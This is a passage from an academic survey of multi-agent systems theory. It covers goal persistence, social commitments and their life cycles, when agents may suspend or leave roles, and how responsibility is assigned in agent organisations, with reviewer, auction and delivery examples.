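Persistence can also be unhelpful. If the chair finds another reviewer on Wednesday and no longer needs this one, a single-minded agent carries on because it has not delivered the review and still could. The chair could release it only if the designer had made "the chair still wants the review" the reason for the goal. Shapiro and Brewka, in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, describe an agent of roughly this kind. It adopts a goal when someone asks it to, and keeps the goal until that person cancels the request or the agent believes the goal is impossible. If it later learns that it was wrong about this, it may take up the goal again. A reviewer that gave up because the website was down for an hour could then return to work, whereas Rao and Georgeff's single-minded rule alone gives it no reason to.

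The adaptive agent is the hardest to rely on. It is most likely to reconsider when many new opportunities appear, regardless of how badly someone needs its current job done. Singh's levels have a similar limitation. Suppose a review is worth 5 units of effort to the agent, and a missing review costs the conference 20. An agent that considers only its own benefit reconsiders once it has spent well over 5 units. A designer could make the agent include the conference's loss and set the level at 25, so the chair could rely on it much more. But the agent would still set this level itself, and could lower it without asking her the next time it deliberates.

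## What does a commitment to another agent add, and is it an internal state?

A promise from the reviewing agent would protect the programme chair better than the agent's internal commitment does. In his 1995 account of social commitment, Castelfranchi tried to define what a promise adds.

### Why two intentions don't make a promise

Besides a debtor and a creditor, a social commitment in Castelfranchi's account has a content (the action or result the debtor owes) and a witness (a third agent before whom the debtor makes the commitment). If you promise your neighbour, in front of her brother, that you will feed her cat, feeding the cat is the content and her brother is the witness. He could help if you and she later disagree about what you promised.

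Without the promise, you might still intend to feed the cat because you like it, and your neighbour might still intend to go away and leave it at home. Her brother might tell each of you about the other's plan. If you then changed your mind and went away too, the cat would go hungry and your neighbour might be annoyed, but you wouldn't have broken your word. She would have had good reason to predict that you would feed the cat, but no claim on you.

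On Castelfranchi's account, a promise gives the person who receives it, the creditor, rights that she lacked before. She may check whether the debtor is doing what he promised, demand that he do it, protest if he doesn't, and sometimes seek compensation. These rights don't follow from what the two parties privately intend, which is why Castelfranchi holds that a social commitment is more than two internal ones. Insincere promises also support his view, since someone who promises to feed the cat without intending to still has the commitment.

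Castelfranchi (1997) argued in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* that important kinds of cooperation need agents with beliefs and intentions, although cognition, communication and agreement are not enough to explain cooperation.

### Singh's form and its operations

Singh had already separated internal from social commitments in 1991, and he and his colleagues turned the social kind into something that programs can compute with. They usually write it as:

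C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor commits to the creditor that the result will come about if the condition does. An unconditional promise has a condition that is already true. An earlier version, in Singh's *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999), also included the group within which the commitment arises, such as an online marketplace. The group supplies the norms and settles disputes, so it partly serves the same role as Castelfranchi's witness.

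Singh lists six operations on commitments:

| Operation | Effect | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | the commitment begins | the debtor |
| Discharge | the result comes about, which fulfils the commitment | whoever brings about the result |
| Cancel | the debtor revokes the commitment | the debtor, subject to the group's policies |
| Release | the debtor no longer owes anything | the creditor or the group |
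| Delegate | a new debtor replaces the old one | the new debtor or the group |
| Assign | a new creditor replaces the old one | the current creditor, if authorised, or the group |

According to Singh, an agent typically creates commitments by adopting a role. For example, a reviewer who joins a conference commits to the chair to review any paper the chair assigns her. Duties to a whole group fit the same form if the group is the creditor.

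A commitment resembles an obligation owed to one counterparty, and Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, agrees that an active commitment corresponds to such an obligation. But he thinks a commitment must trace back to something the debtor itself communicated, whereas a designer can simply impose an obligation. The parties can also transfer or end a commitment using the operations in the table.

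### A purchase, state by state

*A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) defines the states a commitment passes through. It is *null* before anyone creates it, *conditional* while its condition is still open, and *detached* once the condition is true. It ends as *satisfied*, *violated*, *expired* or *terminated*.

The shopping agent's purchase of the camera involves two commitments:

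- Payment: C(buyer, seller, the buyer wins, the buyer pays 90 euros by Thursday)
- Delivery: C(seller, buyer, the buyer pays by Thursday, the seller sends the camera by Saturday)

One agent's commitment to another does not imply a commitment in return. A merchant who offers coffee at a certain price owes coffee to anyone who pays, but the offer alone does not oblige any customer to pay.

| Event | Payment | Delivery |
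|---|---|---|
| Before the auction | null | null |
| Sunday: the buyer bids 90 euros on the seller's listing | conditional | conditional |
| Monday: the auction closes and the buyer wins | detached | conditional |
| Wednesday: the buyer pays | satisfied | detached |
| Friday: the seller sends the camera | satisfied | satisfied |

The buyer's bid creates both commitments, but it doesn't bind the seller against its will. The seller agreed to deal with the winner when it listed the camera.

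The purchase could also have ended differently:

- If a rival wins, the payment commitment expires, because its condition can no longer come true.
- If the house lets the buyer withdraw its bid on Sunday, the buyer cancels a conditional commitment, which is then terminated. If it cancels on Tuesday, after it has won, the commitment is violated.
- If the seller lets the buyer off on Tuesday, the payment commitment is terminated and nobody has violated anything.
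- If the seller sends the camera on Tuesday without waiting for the money, it has satisfied its own commitment, and the buyer still has to pay.

An AGENT-0 program deletes a commitment that it can no longer keep. In Telang and colleagues' account, the commitment stays on record as violated, so a marketplace can base a penalty on it. They leave the penalty itself out of the commitment because they see it as a matter for the marketplace.

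The life cycle has a gap. A debtor can also suspend an active commitment and reactivate it later, and a missed deadline counts as a violation only if the commitment is detached at the time. A buyer could therefore suspend its debt on Wednesday without the seller's agreement and let the Thursday deadline pass, and the rules would record no violation at that point.

### Commitments made of beliefs and intentions

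Some researchers accepted Castelfranchi's concept but wanted to express it in the logic they already used for single agents. In *Social and individual commitment*, Cavedon, Rao and Tidhar (1997) formalised aspects of his account within the BDI framework to distinguish different kinds of social behaviour. Dunin-Keplicz and Verbrugge (2004) formalised social commitments as one of several motivational attitudes in a team, alongside collective intentions.

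The joint-intention theory of Levesque, Cohen and Nunes relies on mutual belief. Two agents mutually believe something if each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Roughly, agents are jointly committed to a result if they mutually believe that it hasn't been achieved yet and that they all want it, and if they keep it as a goal until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. A member who privately finds out that the task is over must still try to make this known to the others. This requirement protects teammates in a way that a persistent goal alone doesn't.

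These accounts are attractive because they connect a commitment directly to action. If having a commitment includes having an intention, a theory of how agents act on intentions also explains why they keep their promises.

### Singh's case for a public relation

Singh thinks this approach is wrong to locate commitments inside the agent. In an open system, nobody outside an agent can inspect its beliefs and intentions, or even assume that it has the same architecture as other agents. If a commitment depended on these internal details, outsiders could not tell whether it existed or whether the debtor had broken it.

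Yet people make these judgements easily. In Singh's example, a friend promises him a lift to the airport and doesn't turn up. The friend is trustworthy and didn't mean to deceive him, so he probably forgot or had an emergency. He has still violated his commitment, and Singh can tell this from the fact that he didn't turn up, though the friend's state of mind matters to whether Singh should forgive him.

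Courts also infer what people intended from their conduct, for instance in fraud trials, but they rely on what they know about people in general. They have no comparable knowledge of a bidding program that a stranger wrote last week. Singh's argument is therefore strong as a case against using mental states to test whether an agent has kept its word, but weaker as a case about what a commitment consists of, because a mental state can be part of a commitment even if it is hard to verify.

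His objections to mutual belief do address that second point. Suppose Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, and Alessia suspects that the offer may only be meant to keep her from accepting someone else's. They have no mutual belief that Bianca will supply the camera, but Alessia can still complain if Bianca doesn't honour the offer. Mutual belief is also fragile. It requires each of them to believe that the other believes, and so on without end, so it is lost if Alessia develops a doubt at even the hundredth level. Nobody would say that such a doubt frees Bianca from her commitment.

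When programs exchange messages over a network and the messages can take any amount of time to arrive, the programs can generally have only the mutual beliefs they started with. Suppose Alessia's agent sends an acceptance. It doesn't know whether Bianca's agent has received it, so Bianca's agent confirms, but now Bianca's agent doesn't know whether the confirmation has arrived. Each further message leaves its sender with the same doubt, so no number of messages is enough. Singh says that researchers get round this by assuming that a single message is enough. He thinks they usually hide this assumption in their programs and leave it out of their theories.

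This also counts against Fasli's definition of a social commitment, because it requires mutual belief as well as an intention. It counts less against joint-intention theory as an account of teams whose members talk face to face, because everyone can see that everyone has heard.

### Does the creditor have to accept?

Castelfranchi agrees with Singh about reduction, but the two disagree about how much the parties' minds matter. According to Singh, who is himself a party to the debate, Castelfranchi holds that a commitment depends strongly on patterns of belief, goal and intention, and that it begins only when the creditor accepts it. Otherwise a debtor could "commit" to harming the creditor, and a threat would count as a commitment.

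For Singh, a commitment exists once the debtor declares it. A shopper can read an offer, say nothing for a week and then buy at the stated price, and the offer was valid all along. He adds that a creditor who doesn't want a commitment can ignore it or release the debtor. If a creditor's acceptance matters in some particular deal, the parties can make it the condition:

C(Alessia, Bob, C(Bob, Alessia, goods, pay), goods)

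Alessia commits to sending the goods if Bob commits to paying for them when they arrive. Bob's acceptance is now itself a commitment, and Alessia's offer has a clear status while he considers it.

The disagreement makes less difference for conditional offers than it seems to, because under the life cycle of Telang and colleagues, a debtor can cancel a conditional commitment without violating it if nobody has taken up the offer. But an unconditional promise has a condition that is true from the start, so it is detached as soon as the debtor makes it. If Bob promises Alessia a puppy she doesn't want and then changes his mind, he has violated a commitment unless she released him first. Castelfranchi's version gives the more natural answer here.

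They also differ over cancellation. Singh lets debtors cancel at will and leaves the marketplace to decide the consequences. A merchant who cancels because a tsunami has destroyed the factory, and refunds the money, may face no penalty, but one who cancels because he can now charge someone else more may lose his account. Requiring the creditor's consent would rule out both cancellations, and Singh objects that this would take away the debtor's autonomy. Without that requirement, the creditor depends on the marketplace to enforce its rules, and Singh accepts that a customer who joins a badly run marketplace has made a mistake.

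### Public attitudes that belong to the role

Boella and van der Torre proposed a way to describe beliefs and intentions without examining an agent's internal state. They ascribe public mental attitudes to the role and leave the holder's own attitudes private. For example, under an auction's rules, a winning bid could give the buyer role the intention to pay. Anyone who has seen the bid and knows the rules can infer this intention. The program in the role may have no such intention, but the other participants are entitled to treat it as if it did, and to object if its later moves are inconsistent with that intention.

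This answers the objection about verification, because the role's attitudes depend only on public messages and rules. It also keeps the reasoning that makes BDI models useful. For example, if the buyer role publicly intends to pay by Thursday, it shouldn't also announce that it will spend the money elsewhere on Wednesday.

But once the intention belongs to the role, it no longer explains what the holder does. It works as a standard for judging the holder, much as a commitment does in Singh's account. It also doesn't specify who may demand payment, so the rules still have to name a creditor. The proposal seems to settle what outsiders can check but leave open why the program would pay.

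### Where is the commitment stored?

In Telang and colleagues' model, each agent has its own beliefs, goals and commitments, and both the debtor and the creditor store a copy of every commitment between them. What they call the social state exists only in these copies. The model has no public register of commitments, although one might expect one if a commitment is a public relation. *Maintenance Commitments and Goals*, an earlier technical report by the same team (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2014), even describes any commitment as "part of the mental state of both agents".

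So a commitment leaves an internal state in each party, and this stored copy can cause behaviour as Shoham's entries did. On the public account, however, neither copy determines what the debtor owes, so the buyer still owes 90 euros even if a crash erases its copy.

Telang and colleagues avoid the problem of copies that disagree by assuming that messages arrive instantly, so both copies always show the same state. This is close to the assumption Singh criticises in theories of mutual belief. But Telang and colleagues state their assumption openly, and they point to earlier work by Chopra and Singh on how agents can use extra messages to make their copies match when communication is slower. Matching copies are also easier to achieve than mutual belief, because neither agent needs an endless series of beliefs about the other.

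The 2014 report makes commitments depend more on the debtor's beliefs than the public account should allow. It covers commitments to keep something true over time, such as an engine manufacturer's commitment to an airline to keep an engine in good order. If the engine deteriorates, the commitment moves to a state that calls for repair, but only when the manufacturer believes that something is wrong. If only the airline has noticed, the state doesn't change, and the airline has to persuade the manufacturer. Apart from cancelling the commitment outright, the manufacturer can violate it only from the repair state. A manufacturer that never looks at the engine could therefore avoid a violation, even though Singh's argument was meant to remove this dependence on private belief.

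### Commitments without goals, and goals without commitments

Singh's best example of a commitment without a supporting goal is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats because it expects some people not to turn up. It is committed to boarding each passenger, but it can't have the goal of boarding all of them. If exactly 20 stay away, it keeps every commitment that still applies. If 105 turn up, it violates five commitments and pays compensation. Singh denies that overselling the flight is deception, because the airline may sincerely believe that no more than 100 will come.

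More commonly, an agent has a goal without a commitment to another agent. Before the auction, the shopping agent has the goal of getting a camera but has promised nobody anything, so it can drop the goal without giving anyone grounds to complain.

Goals and commitments can therefore come apart, but an agent that never connected them would be useless to everyone, including its owner. Telang and colleagues connect them with what they call practical rules. These are options that a designer can give to an agent, and the agent may decline to use them. Here is how the main rules could produce a purchase in which the buyer pays on delivery:

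1. The buyer has an active goal of getting a camera and can't make one. The *entice* rule suggests creating C(buyer, seller, the camera arrives, the buyer pays).
2. The seller, as creditor, would like the money. The *detach* rule suggests that it adopt the goal of delivering the camera.
3. The camera arrives. The buyer's goal is satisfied, and its commitment becomes detached.
4. The *deliver* rule suggests that the buyer adopt the goal of paying.
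5. The buyer pays, which satisfies both the new goal and the commitment.

After the third step, the buyer has what it wanted, so an agent with only its original goal would stop there. The new goal comes from the commitment. The commitment is a public relation, but it can guide the agent's behavior because the agent stores a copy of it and has a rule that turns it into a goal.

By contrast, the *withdraw offer* rule suggests cancelling a commitment if the goal behind the offer fails or the agent drops that goal, on the grounds that the commitment is "of no value" any more. This is reasonable for an offer that nobody has taken up, but the 2019 version of the rule doesn't check whether the other side has already delivered. For example, a buyer's goal might be to have both a camera and a lens, from two different sellers. If the camera arrives and the lens then sells out, the goal has failed,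 so the rule permits the buyer to cancel its commitment to pay for the camera. The team's 2014 version, for goals of keeping something true, was safer because it applied only to offers whose condition had not yet come true.

The *give up* rule lets a debtor with no goal of fulfilling a detached commitment cancel it, and so violate it, because the debtor may be better off accepting the sanctions.

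### What the proofs cover

Telang and colleagues prove that agents following these rules keep returning to what they call a coherent state. Roughly, an agent is coherent if each commitment and the goals related to it match, so that a detached commitment comes with an active goal of fulfilling it, and a suspended commitment comes with suspended goals. The strongest version of the theorem says that whenever an agent is incoherent, it will be coherent at some later point, provided that:

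- no agent switches one of its top-level goals on and off for ever;
- no goal or commitment remains unresolved for ever;
- every agent eventually applies a rule that is applicable.

The second condition is a strong assumption. In several steps of the proof, an agent ignores the relevant rule, but the mismatch still ends because nothing can stay unresolved forever.

Coherence also guarantees a creditor little. A buyer that has its camera and no goal of paying is incoherent. It can become coherent by adopting the goal, or by cancelling the commitment and accepting the violation. Both satisfy the theorem, though the seller would prefer the first. Telang and colleagues would like to prove that agents achieve their top-level goals, but this would need further assumptions about what the agents can do together, how persistent they are and whether their goals are jointly feasible, and they leave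 it to a future article.

The theory does not cover the overbooked airline. Telang and colleagues require an agent's commitments to be consistent, meaning roughly that if all their conditions come true, all their results can too. Once we account for the plane's 100 seats, the airline's 120 commitments fail this test, even though passengers make claims based on such commitments every day.

Duties that come with a role fit the theory imperfectly. Telang and colleagues assume that commitments arise from the debtor's goals, as the buyer's did. One of their conditions for coherence is that a commitment which serves none of the debtor's own top-level goals must already be satisfied, expired, terminated or violated. A reviewer whose commitment came with her role, and who gets nothing she wants from being assigned a paper, is therefore incoherent from the moment she takes the role until she delivers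 the review or the commitment ends in another way. They acknowledge that agents might instead derive their goals from commitments they acquire on joining a society, and say that a modified version of the theory could handle this. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* later extended coherence to commitments to keep something true, and to a system of agents as a whole.

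## When may an agent suspend or leave a role?

A reviewer who gets nothing she wants from the papers she has to read has a motive for giving up her role, but she may not have permission to leave. If the conference lets her go, she may still have to keep the papers confidential. The chair may also remove her when she would like to carry on.

The strategies for keeping and dropping goals deal only with motive. An open-minded agent stops reviewing once it no longer has the goal, whether or not anyone has agreed.

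### A buyer that leaves before paying

The four role operations come from *Enacting and Deacting Roles in Agent Programming* (2004), by Dastani, van Riemsdijk and colleagues. They say that leaving a role depends partly on the community in which the agent holds it, but for simplicity they assume that an agent may always leave.

A buyer at an auction illustrates a drawback of this assumption. This example is inferred from the model's rules; Dastani and colleagues do not discuss it.

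1. The auction closes, and the agent comes to believe that it has bought the camera for 90 euros.
2. The buyer role has a rule that turns this belief into the goal of paying, but the interpreter has not yet applied it.
3. The agent leaves the role, which deletes the role's objectives, plans and rules, including the rule about payment.
4. The agent still believes that it bought the camera, because leaving a role doesn't remove beliefs. But none of its own rules connects buying with paying, so it never forms the goal.

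The agent still owes 90 euros, and nothing in its goals, plans or rules now leads it to pay. Leaving a moment later would not have helped, since the operation would then have deleted the goal of paying along with the rest of the bundle. This can happen without the agent being dishonest, because its programmer may have told it to leave the role once it had won, which seems natural when the role's objective is to win the lot.

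Suspending the role does less damage, because the rule stays in storage and the agent can still pay if it reactivates the role in time. But the model doesn't require the agent to reactivate the role before the deadline.

The auction house could refuse to let a buyer leave until it has paid, but it can only keep treating the agent as a buyer. It can't make a stranger's program keep reasoning with a rule it has deleted. The leaving operation could instead move unfinished duties into the agent's own bundle. This depends on the agent's programmer, and in the example there is no goal to move yet, so the operation would also have to look for rules that are about to apply. A public record of the debt depends least on the agent, because deleting a bundle doesn't alter the record. It gives the seller a claim but doesn't make the agent pay.

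### Conditions attached to the role

*Temporal Aspects of Dynamic Role Assignment* (Odell, Van Dyke Parunak and two colleagues, 2004) classifies the ways an agent's roles can change over time. It distinguishes occupying a role from being active in it. "Classify" puts an agent in a role and "declassify" makes the role vacant again, while "activate" and "suspend" switch an occupied role between active and suspended. These operations correspond closely to adopting, leaving, activating and suspending a role, but they describe only the position and don't cover what happens to the goals and rules of the agent that fills it.

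Someone still has to specify when each change may happen. Ward and Henderson-Sellers (2009), in *Utilizing Dynamic Roles for Agents*, attach three kinds of condition to a role:

- preconditions, which must hold before an agent takes the role, for example that certain resources are available;
- invariants, which must hold for as long as the agent has the role;
- postconditions, which must hold immediately after the agent drops it.

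Each kind can concern the agent's own state or its surroundings. If an invariant fails, the role becomes invalid and the agent drops it. A working colour sensor could be an invariant for the robot that searches rooms for coloured blocks. If the sensor broke, the robot would lose the role without having breached anything.

For the buyer, having enough money could be an invariant and having paid could be a postcondition, so an agent that left without paying would fail to meet the role's conditions. But suppose the buyer wins the camera and the agent's owner then empties the account. The agent must drop the role at once because the invariant has failed, but it can't meet the postcondition because it can't pay. Ward and Henderson-Sellers regard the postconditions as the role's target, the result that justifies taking it on, and an agent may fail to reach it. A designer would therefore need separate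 postconditions for an agent that drops the role in failure, such as having told the seller, who could then offer the camera to someone else.

Ward and Henderson-Sellers also number each adoption of a role, because an agent may hold the same role twice. An agent bidding in two auctions can then leave one without affecting its duties in the other. They tested their model informally, by checking whether it could explain example applications from the research literature, so there is little evidence yet of how such conditions work in a running system.

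### Duties that outlast the role

A role can also end without the agent deciding anything. Günay and Yolum, in *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems*, define a role as a label, a set of commitments, and the conditions that make it active or passive. Their reviewer role becomes active when the conference closes submissions and passive when it notifies the authors, after which the role no longer binds anyone.

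Günay and Yolum also ask what happens to open commitments when an agent stops holding a role. The agent can presumably drop its conditional commitments, such as a promise to review any paper the chair assigns, if the chair has assigned none. Active commitments are harder to settle. If the review period ends before a reviewer has delivered her review, the role that gave rise to her commitment no longer exists, and Günay and Yolum leave open whether she has violated it.

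If a reviewer's role ends before she has submitted her reviews, it seems better to say that she has broken her commitment. Otherwise, any reviewer could escape her duties by waiting. But the commitment then needs its own deadline, before the role ends. If reviews are due on 1 June and the role ends when authors are notified on 15 June, she has already been in breach for two weeks, and the end of the role doesn't undo that.

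Other duties should continue for years. In the same model, a commitment to *keep* something true, such as a web administrator's commitment to keep the conference's site running, ends only when the creditor releases the debtor. A reviewer's duty not to reveal what she has read could be a commitment of this kind, lasting until the chair released her. But the rule that the role stops binding after notification implies that the duty ends on that day. A designer can avoid this contradiction by letting the commitment outlast the role that created it. The reviewer would then remain bound by the promise she made on joining the committee, even after her role ended.

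*Reasoning about the dynamics of social behaviour* (Fasli, 2003) allows agents to drop both their commitments and their roles, so an agent can always leave, but it may have to bear the consequences when others exercise their rights. Those consequences depend on the right, and a creditor may lose the means of enforcing a duty before the duty ends. A football team that can punish a player only by excluding him cannot punish one who has already quit, while a seller can still pursue a former buyer for payment.

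### Moise and JaCaMo

An organisation can keep track of roles and duties in software that is separate from the agents. Moise is a language for describing such an organisation, and Hübner, Sichman and Boissier developed a version called Moise+. A description has three parts. The structural part lists groups and roles, including how many agents may hold each role and which roles one agent may combine. The functional part divides a collective goal into smaller goals and groups these into "missions". The normative part specifies which missions each role permits or obliges its holders to commit to, and by when.

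*Multi-agent oriented programming with JaCaMo* (Boissier, Bordini and colleagues, 2013) presents a platform that combines Moise with Jason, the language for BDI agents, and with a system for building shared objects that agents can observe and use. Some of these objects hold the current state of the organisation.

1. An agent asks to adopt the reviewer role. The platform checks that the committee has room and that the agent holds no incompatible role.
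2. The chair starts the reviewing process. Its reviewing mission includes the goals of reading a paper and submitting a review.
3. Because the agent is a reviewer, the platform creates an obligation for it to commit to this mission by a deadline.
4. The agent observes the obligation as an event, and its own plans determine whether it commits.
5. Once it has committed and a goal in the mission is ready for work, the platform creates a further obligation to achieve that goal, again with a deadline.
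6. If the agent achieves the goal in time, it has fulfilled the obligation. If not, the platform registers a failure, and other agents can respond with a sanction.

Adopting a role and committing to a mission are separate acts. An agent that adopts the reviewer role without committing to the reviewing mission breaches its duty to commit, but it has not yet breached any duty to review.

The separation also affects how an agent leaves. Under the platform's standard rules, an agent can't give up a mission whose goals are unfinished, and it should be free of missions before it gives up the role. The platform rejects any operation that would break such a rule, whereas it lets an agent miss a deadline and records the failure. In this organisation, the buyer who left early would still count as a buyer, and its obligation to pay would remain outside its memory. It could still ignore that obligation,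 because the platform controls what counts as leaving but not whether the agent keeps working.

A strict rule of this kind can keep an agent in a role it has good reason to leave. If a reviewing agent's owner shuts it down permanently, the conference gains little from listing it as a reviewer until the deadline. The conference would do better to accept the agent's resignation, record the unfinished review as a breach and give the paper to someone else.

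### Telling partners before stopping

In a team, the people who most need to know that a member has stopped are usually the other members. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes built this into their theory of joint commitment by giving each member a "weak goal" in place of an ordinary one. A member's weak goal to achieve p takes one of two forms:

- if it believes that p is still open, it has the goal of achieving p;
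- if it believes that p is already true, can never be true or no longer matters, it has the goal that all members mutually believe this.

In a joint persistent goal, their formal version of such a commitment, each member keeps at least this weak goal until the members mutually believe that they can stop. Suppose a band is preparing a concert and the guitarist learns that the venue has closed. She can stop practising without asking anyone, but she still has the goal of letting the others know. If she merely loses interest, she has no ground for stopping unless the band's shared reason for playing covers that case.

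Programs on a network generally can't reach new mutual beliefs, so a working system has to use a weaker duty to tell partners, such as sending one message and waiting for one acknowledgement.

In *Controlling cooperative problem solving in industrial multi-agent systems using joint intentions*, Jennings (1995) extended the idea from shared goals to shared plans. Under what he calls joint responsibility, an agent may drop its commitment to the goal on much the same grounds as before. It may drop its commitment to the agreed plan if the plan's result is already available, if the plan won't produce that result, if the team can't carry it out, or if someone has failed to do their part. In either case, it must tell its partners. The distinction matters because the team may need a new plan if it still has the goal, but can stop if it doesn't.

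Jennings implemented joint responsibility in a system called GRATE* and tried it on electricity network management, where several programs cooperate to diagnose faults. He compared agents that followed joint responsibility with agents that worked together without it, and reported that the explicit model helped, particularly when joint work ran into difficulty.

An example with invented figures shows how such a benefit could arise. Two agents each start an hour's work on a fault, and after ten minutes one of them discovers that the alarms came from routine maintenance. If it stops without telling its partner, the partner wastes another 50 minutes. Suppose that checking the conditions for stopping takes the pair one minute on every job. If one job in ten is a false alarm like this, the checks save an average of five minutes per job, well over the minute they take. If only one in a hundred is,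 they save half a minute, which is less than they take. The time saved equals the time spent checking when one job in fifty is a false alarm.

Electricity management is a favourable setting for this rule, because the operator wants the whole system to work and can install the same cooperative behaviour in every agent. The experiments therefore support joint responsibility as a way to organise a cooperative team, but they don't show that an agent built by an outside party would give notice when it would benefit more from staying silent.

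An agent that gives up a task also has to know whom to tell. In *A Tuning Machine for Cooperative Problem Solving*, Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge contrast researchers who plan a proof together with spies who are looking for the same man. The researchers discuss everything and check on each other's progress. Each spy knows only his own task, and may not know the main goal or who else is involved. A researcher who gives up on a lemma can tell the colleague whose theorem depends on it, while a spy can at most tell the mastermind who gave him the task. A duty to inform one's partners therefore has to take a different form in each group.

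### When notice is not enough

Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, think that a team needs a stricter rule, under which a member may not stop on its own judgement. Each member intends that the group carry out its activity, and these intentions must have the same content. If one friend intends that they cook dinner together today at seven and the other intends that they do so tomorrow at nine, they won't cook together. To keep the intentions aligned, members may change them only in accordance with a decision of the whole group, not individually or as a subgroup.

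Designers of computer agents must specify what each agent can submit and when, which combinations of submissions produce a group decision, and how every agent learns of it. Requiring unanimous consent protects members from desertion, but it would also let one member hold the others to a concert that all of them want to cancel. A majority vote would avoid this, but it would bind the minority to changes they opposed.

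The decision exists outside the members' minds. It obliges each member to update an intention, and a member that fails to do so is still subject to the decision.

Grosz and Hunsberger exempt an agent's intentions about her own actions from this rule of group control, because nobody else decides about those actions. When the band assigns the drumming to one member, she acquires an intention to drum, and the exemption taken alone would let her drop it without asking. But she also shares the band's intention that *she* do the drumming, which she can't change alone. If she drops only her own intention, she still intends that she will drum but doesn't intend to drum. The exemption therefore seems to let her decide how to do the job but not whether to do it.

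An agent that breaks the rule by deserting no longer meets the conditions for collaborative activity. Those conditions do not determine what the agent owes, such as a share of the deposit on the hall.

### Too many duties for the time available

An agent may be willing but unable to do everything its role requires. Suppose a chair assigns five papers to a reviewer who has time for three. Günay and Yolum call a set of commitments feasible if events could unfold so that the agents fulfil all of them. Feasibility doesn't guarantee that they will, but if the set is infeasible, at least one commitment will fail unless something changes. Designers often can't prevent infeasibility by fixing the workload in advance, since a conference may receive more papers than predicted.

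Resigning would be a poor response, because the chair would need five new reviews instead of two. Günay and Yolum discuss three ways for the agent to keep its role.

Delegation passes a duty to someone else. In one example, a professor has to attend a conference at the same time as a lecture, and a teaching assistant has a standing commitment to accept whatever the professor delegates. The assistant must be able to give the lecture and be free at that hour. Usually only the assistant knows this, so the professor has to ask first. The department, the creditor for the lecture, is not a party to the standing commitment, although it may care a good deal who teaches. A safer rule would require its consent too, or limit in advance what professors may delegate.

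Compensation creates a new duty when an agent violates an old one. For example, a professor who misses a lecture commits to giving another one later. The violation remains on record, and the new lecture may clash with something else the professor has to do.

If neither is possible, the agent has to choose which commitments to break. A role can include a ranking, for example one that puts conferences before lectures. Otherwise the agent might favour the creditor whose opinion matters more to it, or break as few commitments as possible. Suppose a reviewer has 12 hours, four short papers that take 3 hours each and one long paper that takes 6. She can drop the long paper and finish the rest, or keep it and drop two short ones. Dropping the long paper breaks fewer commitments, but it is the wrong choice if the chair has three other reviews of every short paper and none of the long one. She can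 find this out only by asking the chair, and she has to ask while the chair still has time to act.

Two roles can conflict even when an agent has time for both. At a conference with anonymous submissions, a chair needs to see authors' names to assign reviewers, while a reviewer must not see them. Günay and Yolum call such roles mutually exclusive and hold that one agent can't fill both at once. But they consider conflicts only between active roles, so an agent could suspend its reviewer role, look up the names as chair, then suspend that role and return to reviewing. The two roles would never be active together, but the agent would remember the names. If a role's duties restrict what an agent may know, the organisation has to exclude any agent that has *ever* held the other role at the same conference.

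The table brings together the main grounds for stopping. Where the models disagree, it gives both answers.

| Ground for stopping | Who must agree | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has done everything the role required | nobody, though the organisation may first check that the work is complete | lasting duties, such as confidentiality |
| The role reaches its scheduled end | nobody | lasting duties and earlier breaches; the status of unfinished work is open unless it had its own deadline |
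| The agent loses interest or finds better work | the creditor or the organisation, if the agent is to leave without a breach | every active duty, and any sanction that still works on someone who has left |
| The agent loses an ability or resource the role depends on | nobody, if the role makes this a condition of holding it | debts already due, and a duty to warn those who rely on it |
| A shared goal is achieved, impossible or pointless | nobody under a joint persistent goal; the whole group under Grosz and Hunsberger's rule | the duty to tell partners, or to follow the group's decision |
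| The agent has more duties than it can fulfil | the deputy, for delegation, and preferably the creditor; the creditor, for release | duties that nobody takes over, and compensation for those it breaks |
| The agent takes a role that excludes this one | the organisation | what the agent learned, which may bar it from returning |
| The organisation removes the agent | the organisation, under its own rules | lasting duties, and debts to anyone who has not released it |

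## What does it mean for an agent to be responsible for what its role requires?

When a role's work doesn't get done, people ask who was responsible. They may want to know who had the task, who caused the failure, who is to blame or who has to explain it, and each question can have a different answer.

Suppose a shop has promised a customer a parcel by Friday, and four programs run deliveries from its depot. The manager gives the job to the driver of van 3, but the parcel's label wrongly lists van 7. The clerk, whose role includes passing on corrections, knows about the mistake but works on something else and tells nobody. The loader follows the label and puts the parcel in van 7. The driver of van 3 delivers everything on board, and the customer gets nothing.

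| Question | Agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the task? | the driver | the manager had assigned it the delivery |
| Who caused the failure? | the loader, and also the clerk | the parcel would have arrived if the loader had used van 3 or the clerk had passed on the correction |
| Who is to blame? | the clerk | it knew the label was wrong and could have said so |
| Who has to account for the failure? | the manager | the shop gave it the order and can ask it what went wrong |

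An agent has a task if the plan that its organisation ought to carry out includes an action by that agent. It causes an outcome if its action guarantees the outcome, which would not otherwise have been certain. It is to blame for a breach if it caused the breach and knew beforehand that it would do so and could avoid it. Accountability involves a second party who is entitled to ask for an explanation.

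Under a stricter definition, an agent is accountable only if it had the task from the start and is to blame. This would excuse the manager, which assigned the job properly and didn't know about the label. But the shop still needs an explanation, and the manager is in the best position to get one.

### How responsibility moves between roles

An organisation chart usually shows who can give orders to whom. Two other links between roles also affect who is responsible for what.

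| Link | What it makes possible | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Power | delegating | the recipient now has a duty to do the task |
| Coordination | informing | the recipient now knows what it was told |
| Control | monitoring | the monitor learns whether the work was done and, if not, has a duty to put things right |

Whether an act creates a duty depends on how the agents' roles are linked. The manager's order gives the driver a duty because the manager's role has power over the driver's. The same message from the clerk would only be a request, because the clerk's role has no such power.

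Power, coordination and control links affect different kinds of responsibility. A power link gives a subordinate a duty that it can breach, though the shop may still hold the manager responsible, since the manager received the order first. A coordination link matters for blame because it passes on knowledge, which blame requires. If nobody's role had included telling the loader about corrections, the loader would have made the same mistake and perhaps no program would have been to blame. The fault would then lie in the depot's design. A control link can return a task to the agent that delegated it. When the manager checks on Friday evening and finds that the parcel hasn't arrived, getting it to the customer becomes the manager's job again.

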